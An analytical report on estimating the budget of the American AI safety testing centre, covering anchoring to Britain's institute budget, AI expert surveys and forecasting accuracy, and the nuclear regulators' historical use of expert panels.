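### Britain in the American figures

The American proposals fall into two groups. The first group starts from the centre's current funding and consists of $15 million from the House appropriators, $20 million in the authorising bill and $27 million in the administration's request. The second consists of IFP's $84 million, Obernolte's $100 million and the FAS range of $67–155 million. Britain's £66 million is about $88 million, which is in the middle of the second group and within 5% of IFP's figure.

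Both think tanks cite Britain. FAS compares Britain's one-off founding £100 million with the American centre's $10 million a year. IFP describes its $84 million as on a par with similar organisations. The estimates could be close to the British figure because it influenced them. But the British institute does much of the work that IFP wants done and hires similar people, so an accurate costing should also be close to the British figure. The final numbers fit both explanations. A dated record of IFP's staffing estimates from before anyone looked at Britain's would have helped to distinguish them.

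IFP says the United States would spend $850 million a year on its centre if it spent the same fraction of its total government budget as Britain does. The table shows a recalculation of this figure from Britain's £66 million, using rounded totals for 2025 and $1.33 to the pound.

| Basis of comparison | Britain | United States | American equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets set for departments (in America, the discretionary budget) | £650bn | $1.85tn | $190m |
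| All public spending in Britain, federal spending in America | £1.35tn | $7.0tn | $340m |
| Population | 69.5m | 342m | $430m |
| Public spending at all levels of government | £1.35tn | $11tn | $540m |
| GDP | £3.0tn | $30.5tn | $670m |
| Day-to-day departmental spending in Britain, all federal spending in America | £0.51tn | $7.0tn | $910m |

None of the like-for-like comparisons reaches $850 million. The fourth row, which fits IFP's wording best because its British total includes local government, gives $540 million. The British total would have to be about £540 billion to get $850 million from the whole federal budget. That is close to British departments' day-to-day spending, which excludes state pensions, most welfare payments and debt interest, while the federal budget includes them all. IFP may have compared these two totals, or it may have used a larger figure for the British institute.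 With the second row's totals, about £164 million a year for the institute would also give $850 million.

Even a correct comparison with Britain's budget would be little help in working out what the centre needs, since a test costs about the same whichever country orders it. The $850 million figure makes $84 million look modest, and so does IFP's remark that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet.

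### How far a number can pull an estimate

Psychologists have studied this effect for half a century. In the best-known experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. Although the number had nothing to do with the question, the median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65.

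Researchers often express the effect as an anchoring index, the difference between the two groups' estimates divided by the difference between the two anchors. Here it is 20 divided by 55, or 36%. An index of 0% means people ignored the anchor, and 100% means their estimates moved as far as the anchors did. Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman, who introduced the index in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), found an average of about 50% on a set of general knowledge questions.

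The basic effect is among the largest and most reliably replicated findings in psychology. Richard Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four of these questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 groups. Those who saw a high anchor gave higher estimates on each question, by more than one standard deviation.

Experiments with sums of money have had less consistent results. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked 55 business students whether they would buy various goods for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine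 and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) ran similar experiments with ordinary goods and found at most weak effects. Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof (2020) found no reliable effect on how much people valued a bottle of wine when they could see that the price was random.

Pricing a public good is closer to setting a safety budget, because people have never bought one before. Donald Green and colleagues (1998) asked visitors to a San Francisco science museum what they would pay each year to save 50,000 seabirds from oil spills. Without an anchor, the average was $64. Visitors who were first asked about paying $5 gave an average of $20, and those first asked about $400 gave $143. The index is 31%. People who are asked what reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe is worth also have no experience of the price, and are strongly tempted to take a hint from the question.

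Expertise offers only limited protection against anchoring. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents inspect a house and study a thick packet of information that differed only in the asking price. Agents who saw an asking price of $119,900 valued the house at about $114,000 on average, while those who saw $149,900 valued it at about $129,000. Kahneman later put the anchoring index at 41% for the agents and 48% for business students. Most of the agents denied that the asking price had influenced them.

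An asking price does contain information, as the seller may know something about the house, so the agents are a better parallel to a budget panel than people watching a wheel. An expert who hears Britain's budget should change her estimate somewhat if she had not known it, and only the excess is a bias. But neither she nor the organisers can easily tell how much of the change was reasonable. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) avoided this problem by using a plainly irrelevant number. They had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before suggesting a sentence for a shoplifter. Those who rolled 9 suggested about eight months, and those who rolled 3 suggested about five. The study was small, and sentencing leaves more room for taste than costing does, but the participants were experienced.

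### Last year's budget

The smaller American figures have their own anchor, the previous year's budget. In *A Theory of the Budgetary Process*, Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky (1966) studied 56 non-defence US government agencies from 1947 to 1963. Very simple rules described most of the budgets well. An agency asked for roughly a fixed percentage of what it had received the year before, and Congress gave it roughly a fixed percentage of its request, so one year's budget predicted the next quite closely.

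This is weaker evidence of a bias than it first appears. Most agencies have the same staff and buildings from one year to the next, so their actual needs change slowly. Budgets that grow over time will also correlate strongly with their own past, whatever causes the growth. And the rule sometimes fails badly. Bryan Jones, Frank Baumgartner and James True (1998) examined American budgets from 1947 to 1995 and found that most yearly changes were small, but that very large jumps were much more common than a bell curve would predict.

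Last year's figure is a poor guide to the AI centre's budget because the centre's job has changed so much. Congress settled on $10 million before models could carry out large cyberattacks on their own. IFP notes that the administration also prepared its $27 million request before the release of the two models that IFP considers the first capable of such attacks. The layout of the request makes such a change harder to notice. NIST justified each of the 34 new posts but none of the existing $11 million, so members of Congress have the material to argue about the increase but not about whether the whole sum suits the tasks. Last year's figure has even more influence under a stopgap law, which keeps it in force.

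### Using Britain's budget without copying it

Britain's budget is still useful evidence. The accounts of a working institute include costs that people tend to forget when they build an estimate from tasks, such as failed recruitment or repeated tests. The budget is good evidence that a government can run a serious testing body for about $88 million a year, at least if the body also has access to public computing.

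Britain's budget is most useful as a check on a finished estimate. Britain has more than 100 technical staff, so it spends up to $880,000 for each of them. IFP's equipped centre would spend about $570,000 for each of its 148 non-support posts. Part of the difference comes from British grants to outside researchers, and part from IFP's 148 posts including some policy staff, while the British figure counts only technical staff. If these do not explain the whole difference, IFP has probably left something out, and whoever prepares the next estimate can look for it.

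Experts should therefore give their own figures before they see anyone else's. The organisers can first ask about quantities that experts can't simply copy from a foreign budget, such as how many models the centre should test next year and how many weeks each test takes. After recording the answers, they show the experts what Britain spends and let them revise. Publishing both versions would show how much the British figure changed the panel's estimates. However, many experts in this field already know that figure, so it may influence even their first answers.

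Before settling on a number, a budget panel could list the reasons why Britain's costs might not apply to Washington, which may reduce the influence of the British figure. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) took a used car to about 60 German mechanics and dealers and mentioned either a high or a low value for it. The two groups' estimates differed by roughly 1,000 marks. When the researchers asked for reasons against the value they had mentioned, the difference fell to about 350 marks.

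In a larger survey, the organisers can show each group a different true figure. One group might read that Britain spends about $88 million a year, and another that Canada spends about $7 million. If the first group's average recommendation were $32 million higher than the second's, the anchoring index would be 32 divided by 81, the gap in millions between the two budgets, or about 40%. A third group could make estimates without seeing either figure, as a baseline.

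This comparison needs a fair number of people. If individual estimates typically differ from the average by $50 million, chance alone would often produce a gap of $22 million between two groups of ten, so even a pull of 40% could go unnoticed. With 100 people in each group, the typical gap from chance falls to about $7 million. A panel of a dozen experts is too small for this and should rely on first estimates made in private.

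## Surveys and panels of AI experts: who answers and how accurate they are

Collecting first estimates in private protects a panel from anchoring, but it doesn't help if the organisers pick the wrong people or those people are poor judges. Since 2022 several groups have surveyed AI experts on a larger scale than Good Ancestors did in Australia. None asked what a government body should spend, but their surveys show which experts reply, and some of the forecasts they collected are now old enough to check.

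### The survey of 2,778 researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. It tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%.

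The team tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied much more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took about 16 minutes. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, because an email about AI risk might have attracted people who already worried about it.

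AI Impacts also asked randomly chosen groups the same question in different words. One question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 50%, and their combined answer was 17 years. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance after 34 years. A budget panel could have the same problem, because experts' estimates of a test's median cost may not fit the probability they would give of it costing more than £600,000. So it is worth asking some experts for the cost and others for the probability.

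### Why "more" is not an amount

AI Impacts asked a random subset of respondents whether society should give AI safety research more or less priority than it does now, which was the survey's closest question to one about budgets. Of the 1,329 people who answered, about 70% wanted safety research to get more or much more priority, compared with 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022.

A finance ministry cannot work out a budget from this result. Respondents chose one of five answers, from "much less" to "much more", relative to what they believed society was already doing. If one researcher thinks the world spends $50 million a year on safety research and wants $60 million, and another thinks it spends $1 billion and wants $5 billion, both count among the 70% who wanted more. The question also covered research by companies and universities, and an AI safety body does much that is not research, such as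 briefing ministers.

The baseline has also changed since the survey closed on 24 October 2023, shortly before Britain and the United States announced their institutes. Someone who wanted more then may now think that governments have done enough, or that the need has grown much faster than the spending. AI Impacts could have learned more by asking people to estimate current spending in dollars and then name the amount they wanted. Many would have estimated current spending badly, but the organisers could then have told them the true figure and asked again.

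### What the other 85% might think

Even the share in favour is uncertain, because 85% of the people invited never answered. If *q* is the share of these people who want more priority for safety research, the share among everyone invited is:

0.15 × 0.70 + 0.85 × *q*

Support is 10.5% if none of the non-respondents want more (*q* = 0) and 95.5% if all of them do (*q* = 1). Without further assumptions, it could be anywhere in that range. Counting the people whose addresses the team never found, or whose email bounced, widens the range to between 9% and 96%.

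Sampling error is small compared with the uncertainty from nonresponse. The 70% figure is based on 1,329 answers from a random subset of respondents, which gives it a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Inviting ten times as many people would shrink that margin, but the wide range would narrow only if a larger fraction replied.

Neither extreme is plausible. Most of those invited would be against more priority or indifferent to it only if support among non-respondents were below about 46%, or 24 points lower than among respondents. If the two groups differ by at most 20 points, overall support is between 53% and 87%. The claim that most of these researchers want more safety research therefore holds even with quite a large bias, though the 70% figure may not.

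AI Impacts has some evidence that the bias is not that large. About 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit because the questions about catastrophe annoyed them. Only 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that people who had thought about the subject little or very little gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. The median for all respondents was also 5%, so people already committed to worrying about AI did not produce that result.

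This last check is good evidence on the extinction question but weaker evidence on the priorities question, for which AI Impacts does not report the same comparison. It also cannot detect people who declined because they think such surveys are harmful or silly. When AI Impacts gave non-respondents in 2024 a link to explain why they had not taken part, only 12 people did so, and two of them cited worries about the consequences of this kind of research.

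The team also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely than average to reply. Neither trait was strongly related to people's forecasts about advanced AI. But the shortage of industry researchers would be a bigger problem in a survey about the cost of testing, because many of the people who have run large evaluations work for AI companies.

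### The case against asking researchers for forecasts

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that AI Impacts wrongly treated researchers as though their work gave them special access to the future. They also argue that asking for probabilities of extinction left little room for people who would describe the risks differently. Their own survey, conducted in the summer of 2024, included an open question about what one thing about AI worried respondents most. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and job losses were all more common answers.

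This result is compatible with that of AI Impacts, which found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe in the long run and still worry most about the fake videos she sees every day. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because it had separate categories for alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%), general safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1%). Adding these to the 3% would bring the total to at most 12%, still a small minority.

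The newer survey is larger, but there is less reason to think it represents the field. O'Donovan's team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers and offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the 7,595 people who started the survey, but the team analysed only 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. Because that share is so small, the bounds on any result are even wider than for the AI Impacts survey.

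The objection to forecasting is partly right. Publishing a paper on image recognition does not qualify anyone to predict the next century, and AI Impacts itself warns that the forecasts are unreliable. But a budget requires some forecast, if only of the number of models that will need testing next year. Open questions about worries would be useful earlier, when a government is drafting the mandate and wants to know which problems it has overlooked. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked how government funding for AI should change in different areas, and found much more enthusiasm for health care and education than for military uses. Like the question about priorities, this shows which way respondents think funding should change, but not by how much.

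### A panel that ranked 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, held between September and November 2025. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings per risk ranged from 34 to 163. In all, 214 experts (79%) completed every round.

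The experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this twice for each risk, once assuming governments and companies took no new measures and once assuming they took "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. The average chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5% without new measures and about 12% with them. For weapons and cyberattacks, it fell from 21% to about 12%.

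The comparison can't be used to estimate what safety spending achieves, because it doesn't include the cost of the measures. The organisers considered describing the measures as a percentage of GDP but decided against it, partly because the number might have anchored the answers. One expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another a licensing system with inspectors. The team also did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. A later panel could avoid anchoring by describing a programme as a list of tasks, such as testing every leading model for its ability to assist cyberattacks, and asking a separate group to estimate the cost.

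Another difficulty is that the definition of catastrophe covers either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. At $10 million for each death avoided, which is somewhat below the value US agencies use, a million deaths would count as $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An economist valuing a lower chance of catastrophe would first have to find out which of these the experts had in mind.

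The ranking can still help set a body's mandate. If a body can afford three testing teams, the Delphi results are a reason to assign one to cyberattacks and weapons, which ranked near the top both for expected severity and in a separate question about people's main concerns. Power centralisation also ranked near the top, but better model testing would do little about it, so a high ranking alone does not justify giving the body more money.

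### A panel whose forecasts can be scored

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies methods of prediction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations who have answered surveys roughly every month since June 2025. The organisers chose prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. The experts spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explain their reasoning in writing. Most questions are about quantities that will later be measured, and many ask for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. Once enough questions are settled, the organisers can calculate each expert's calibration.

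The organisers described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for AI and asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for what had happened. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) gives the exact wording. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the first report wrongly presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

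The figure that the LEAP survey report first presented as a probability was a forecast of a vote share. An expert who was nearly certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid, and would therefore answer 23%. In the same way, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate has a 90% chance of winning. Policymakers who read the original report would have seen a probability that nobody on the panel had given. titotal pointed out the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report.

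The material given to experts can also affect their answers. The panel's median forecast was that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. The questionnaire gave a current level of 2%, but a later version of the underlying research implied about 4.1%. An expert who reached 18% by assuming ninefold growth would have answered about 37% using the newer figure. A panel given an outdated cost for one test could make the same kind of error.

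LEAP's experts could help set a budget by forecasting its inputs, such as how many companies will release leading models in 2028 or what an hour of computing will cost. Asking them to predict the American centre's budget would be less useful. A well-informed expert may think the centre needs $84 million but expect Congress to give it $15 million, and only the second number can be checked against what happens.

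### Which research is worth another $10 million

The survey whose questions came closest to funding was much smaller. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had 53 specialists rate 105 areas of research on making AI reliable and secure (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025, *Expert Survey: AI Reliability and Security Research Priorities*). For each area, they said how far they agreed that solving its problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether roughly $10 million of extra funding over two years would bring measurable progress.

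The second question is far more useful than one about priorities because it names a sum. A government that wanted to fund the ten best-rated areas at this level would need about $50 million a year for two years. But the specialists did not say whether $3 million would achieve nearly as much in some areas, or whether others need $100 million to achieve anything. Asking about two or three sums would show where extra money stops helping. Each area may also have had few ratings. If each person rated 20 areas, an average area would get only ten, and two enthusiasts could move it well up the list.

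The results are also about research in general, much of which a university or company could do. They could help a body decide how to divide its grants, but they do not help it estimate the cost of its own testing staff.

### How accurate the experts have been

The best-known comparison of AI experts with practised forecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included specialists in AI, nuclear war, biological threats or existential risk, and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of an earlier tournament on world politics. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

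The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of argument did little to close the gap. There were few AI experts, so their median is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 10%. But a government that based its spending on expected harm could arrive at very different budgets depending on which group it believed.

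Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, one aim of the tournament was to find out whether accuracy on short-term questions is linked to people's views on long-term risks. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions settled by mid-2025, on which superforecasters and specialists did about equally well. The record so far gives no strong reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate on three-year questions, it might not be better at predicting events decades away.

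Both groups were poor at predicting progress in AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. A common measure of error, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens:

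Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

Specialists: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84

Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would have scored 0.25, and lower is better. The specialists were more accurate than the other group, but both groups' forecasts were far from what happened.

More recent forecasts have missed in the same direction. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that models would score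 only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

The LEAP experts did no better on that benchmark. In 2025 their median forecast for the end of 2030 was 75%, and only 23% of them expected a score of 90% or more by then. They also disagreed widely about whether, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%, so one of these groups will score badly whatever happens.

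These misses are related. Faster progress than expected would raise benchmark scores, revenue and mathematical results together, so many of the errors may come from a single mistake. Forecasters have also had time to learn from it. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* described the first LEAP survey to repeat a question from the summer of 2025. A budget office that doubled every new forecast to correct for old errors could overshoot.

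Experts' record of underestimating AI progress matters most for the parts of a budget that depend on what models can do. An expert who expects slow progress will plan to test for fewer dangerous abilities, with shorter tests of each, and will probably set the cost too low. Salaries and rent are less affected. It would be sensible to ask a panel to estimate the cost of the same mandate under two stated rates of progress, to show the government how much money depends on the forecast. The underestimates do not show that AI is more dangerous than people thought, because faster progress could also improve safeguards.

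Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on the examples people see first. In a related experiment, college graduates who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, estimated the risk of extinction from AI to be nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents would have changed their answers so much, since they are used to working with numbers. The result is still a strong reason not to base a budget on one percentage from one questionnaire.

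### Invitations, replies and interests

The choice of whom to invite can bias a survey's result even if everyone replies, and so can the respondents' stake in the outcome. Critics tend to concentrate on low response rates because they are easy to see. The studies differ on all three points.

| Study | Who was invited | Who took part | Who might gain from more safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 15% of working addresses | Researchers who could win grants |
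| O’Donovan and colleagues | A random sample of authors of AI papers | 4% to 8%, depending on how one counts | Researchers who could win grants |
| Saeri and colleagues | Experts on AI risk, including people who nominated themselves | 20% of 826 tracked invitations, plus others | Staff of AI safety bodies and risk specialists |
| Murphy and colleagues | Prominent experts whom policymakers might consult | 339 experts | Policy organisations that work on AI |
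| O'Brien and colleagues | Specialists in AI reliability and security | 53 people | Specialists rating research like their own |

Who is invited to a study largely determines what it can be used for. AI Impacts chose whom to invite by a clear rule that did not depend on anyone's opinion of AI, so its survey is the best guide to what researchers in general think. But most of those researchers have never estimated the cost of a government test, and that would be true even if everyone invited had responded. The Delphi team wanted knowledge of particular risks, so it invited people who work on them. These people probably chose the work because they think the risks are serious. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and also warn that experts who volunteer may be more worried than those who do not.

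Open invitations make it hard to measure the bias in replies. The Delphi team could track 826 invitations, from which 163 people completed the survey. The other 109 participants came through self-nomination or professional networks, and nobody knows how many people saw the call and ignored it. Without that number, researchers can't calculate bounds like those for AI Impacts.

An interest in the funding can affect even an honest, well-informed person who answers every question. The Delphi panel in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* included experts from the British and Korean AI safety institutes. They know more than almost anyone about what such bodies do, but their employers would benefit if governments took the risks more seriously. LEAP's members include people from the Federation of American Scientists, which has proposed raising the American centre's budget to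 several times its present size. Company employees may lean either way, since a stronger government tester could delay their products or reassure their customers.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds AI safety research, helped to fund both the AI Impacts survey and LEAP. AI Impacts replies that it had little reason to please anyone because money for such work has been easy to find, and that much of the funding went on the $50 rewards, which were meant to reduce bias. The published data and questions are better protection against funders' influence than either argument, because sceptics can check them.

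Excluding everyone with a financial interest would leave a budget panel with few people who know what testing costs. The organisers can instead publish each member's employer and funding next to their individual answers, and compare the estimates of members who might gain with those of members who would not. They can also recruit people from neighbouring fields, such as those who test the computer security of banks, who know similar work and would not receive the money. They can also focus on questions whose answers can later be checked against accounts, because an expert who inflates the cost of a test then risks being shown to be wrong.

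This need not cost more than a mass survey. AI Impacts says its rewards to survey respondents cost about $100,000. The same sum would pay a dozen people with experience of running or buying such tests more than $8,000 each, enough for a week or two of careful work on a cost estimate.

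## Nuclear plant safety: how US regulators made expert judgment formal

Nuclear regulators have paid small groups of specialists for careful estimates since the 1970s, because severe reactor accidents are too rare for regulators to work out their frequency by counting them. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) put the operating record of the largest American commercial reactors at about 300 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). None had suffered a core melt, in which the fuel overheats and melts. If melts happened once in 100 reactor-years on average, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none in 300, so the true rate was probably lower. But the record was too short to show whether the rate was one in 1,000 or one in a million.

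The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combined data on pumps and valves with the judgment of engineers and physicists. It publicly withdrew its support for the main result of its first attempt and had to redo the second.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, began the Reactor Safety Study in 1972 to help Congress decide whether to extend a law that limits the industry's liability for accidents. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, directed it with Saul Levine of the commission's staff. The study took three years and cost $3 million, about $18 million in today's money. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), some officials wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe. Others worried about the untried method. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, a commission official,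 who wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The team drew two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and works back to the stuck valves, power cuts or human mistakes that could cause it. In an invented example, a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100. That path leads to a core melt once in 100,000 years, and adding up all such paths gives the plant's total risk. Multiplying the two figures is only correct if the failures are unrelated. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through the cables of several safety systems at once, which made them far more likely to fail together than multiplying their separate failure rates would indicate.

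In 1977, after complaints from Congress about the study, the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review. His group of seven included both critics and defenders of the study. They praised the study's diagrams but rejected much of its arithmetic. They could not tell whether the estimated risk of a core melt was too high or too low, but were certain that the margins of error were too narrow.

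Their worst example concerned the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which help to shut down a reactor, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 tries. If rods fail independently, three fail together once in a trillion tries. If one rod failure in every hundred involves all the rods, the figure is one in a million. Rasmussen's team had no good evidence for any value between these two, and took their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product:

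√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion

An ordinary average gives a very different answer:

(10⁻¹² + 10⁻⁶) ÷ 2 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million

The choice of average therefore changed the result by a factor of 500. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind", and recommended giving bounds in such cases instead of a single number. They also showed that even a little data could help. During a test in Germany, engineers had found that the shutdown system of an American-designed reactor did not work, which was one failure in 659 reactor-years. If such a fault lasts two weeks on average before a monthly test reveals it, the system would fail about 6 times in 100,000 when needed, four to five times the study's estimate.

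Lewis and colleagues thought analysts needed to use subjective probabilities, but should label them clearly and state the limits of their validity. They gave the example of horse racing, where the final odds match the results remarkably well over the long run. But people who set odds on horses see the results every day, whereas nobody had seen a commercial reactor's pressure vessel burst. The group wanted analysts to take extra care with results that depended on judgments about events like that.

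Four months later the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), told Congress that the commission was withdrawing its endorsement of the study's executive summary. The commission also no longer regarded the figure for overall risk as reliable. Its 1975 press release had put a nearby resident's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion a year. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by contrast, argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of four.

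In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. The Reactor Safety Study had identified small leaks of coolant and human error as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. The study was therefore a useful guide to which dangers deserved attention, even though its estimate of total risk was unreliable.

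### NUREG-1150 and its expert panels

The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, estimated the risk of severe accidents at five American plants. The NRC received 55 sets of comments, totaling about 800 pages, on the first draft of February 1987, as well as reports from three review committees. Among other things, critics objected to how the team had chosen its experts and turned their opinions into numbers, and to its poor records of both. The team changed the study so much that the NRC later advised against using the first draft's results. The NRC published a second draft in 1989 and the final report in December 1990.

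The analysis had far more uncertain inputs than any panel could discuss, so under the new procedure the team picked 28 issues for the expert panels. These were issues that seemed likely to have a large effect on the risk and on which the data were weak or contradictory. Project staff handled the other inputs, and for some of them the NRC's own project team served as the panel.

Seven panels considered the 28 issues. The report names 52 members, from national laboratories, reactor manufacturers, engineering firms, universities and the NRC itself. Ten worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which did most of the analysis. One panel member, Joseph Murphy, also helped to manage the whole project. The mix of employers made it harder for one organisation to control the answers, but the members were hardly outsiders. Rasmussen himself sat on the NRC committee that reviewed the second draft.

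Specialists in decision analysis first trained the panel members to express uncertainty as probabilities and warned them about common errors, such as giving ranges that are too narrow. The members heard presentations of the evidence and discussed what each question meant. They then did their own analysis and met again to compare their reasoning. Next, an interviewer questioned each member separately and recorded a probability distribution and the reasons for it. The project team averaged the distributions, with equal weight for each expert, and asked the experts to check the written record. *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (Harper, Breeding and colleagues, 1990) contains much of this material. The NRC did not test the experts on questions with known answers, an approach that others later tried on reactor accidents.

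The team also split hard questions into easier ones. Whether an accident harms the public depends largely on whether the containment, the strong building around the reactor, holds. To estimate the probability that it would fail, the NRC asked one panel how far the pressure inside would rise when molten fuel broke through the reactor vessel, and a panel of structural engineers how much pressure the building could take. A simulation with random draws could then show how often the pressure would exceed the building's strength.

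Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first panel expects a pressure of 70 units with a standard deviation of 15, and the second expects a strength of 100 units with a standard deviation of 10. If both distributions are bell curves, the strength exceeds the pressure by 30 units on average, with a standard deviation of √(15² + 10²) ≈ 18. The pressure exceeds the strength about 5% of the time. Each panel answers only the question it knows about, and a critic who doubts the 5% can check which of the two estimates is responsible.

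Splitting questions does not help with accidents that nobody thought of. The NRC left out sabotage and could not properly measure differences in how committed plant managers were to safety. It warned readers to treat any risk of one in ten million a year or less with caution, because events outside the analysis might matter more. All the committees that reviewed the second draft recommended publishing it without extensive changes.

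### Two studies of the same earthquakes

Some of the largest risks in NUREG-1150 came from earthquakes. Strong earthquakes are so uncommon in the eastern United States that scientists do not fully understand what causes them there. Two teams had therefore used expert judgment to estimate how often shaking of a given strength would occur at each plant site. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the NRC, covered 69 sites. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the power companies fund, covered most of the same sites.

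The NRC considered both methods fundamentally sound, so it calculated the earthquake risk at two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, once with each set of estimates. The table shows the rounded results as the expected number of core-damaging accidents per 100,000 years of reactor operation.

| Plant and measure | Livermore | EPRI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surry, mean | 12 | 2.5 | 5 |
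| Surry, median | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Peach Bottom, mean | 7.7 | 0.3 | 25 |
| Peach Bottom, median | 0.4 | 0.07 | 6 |

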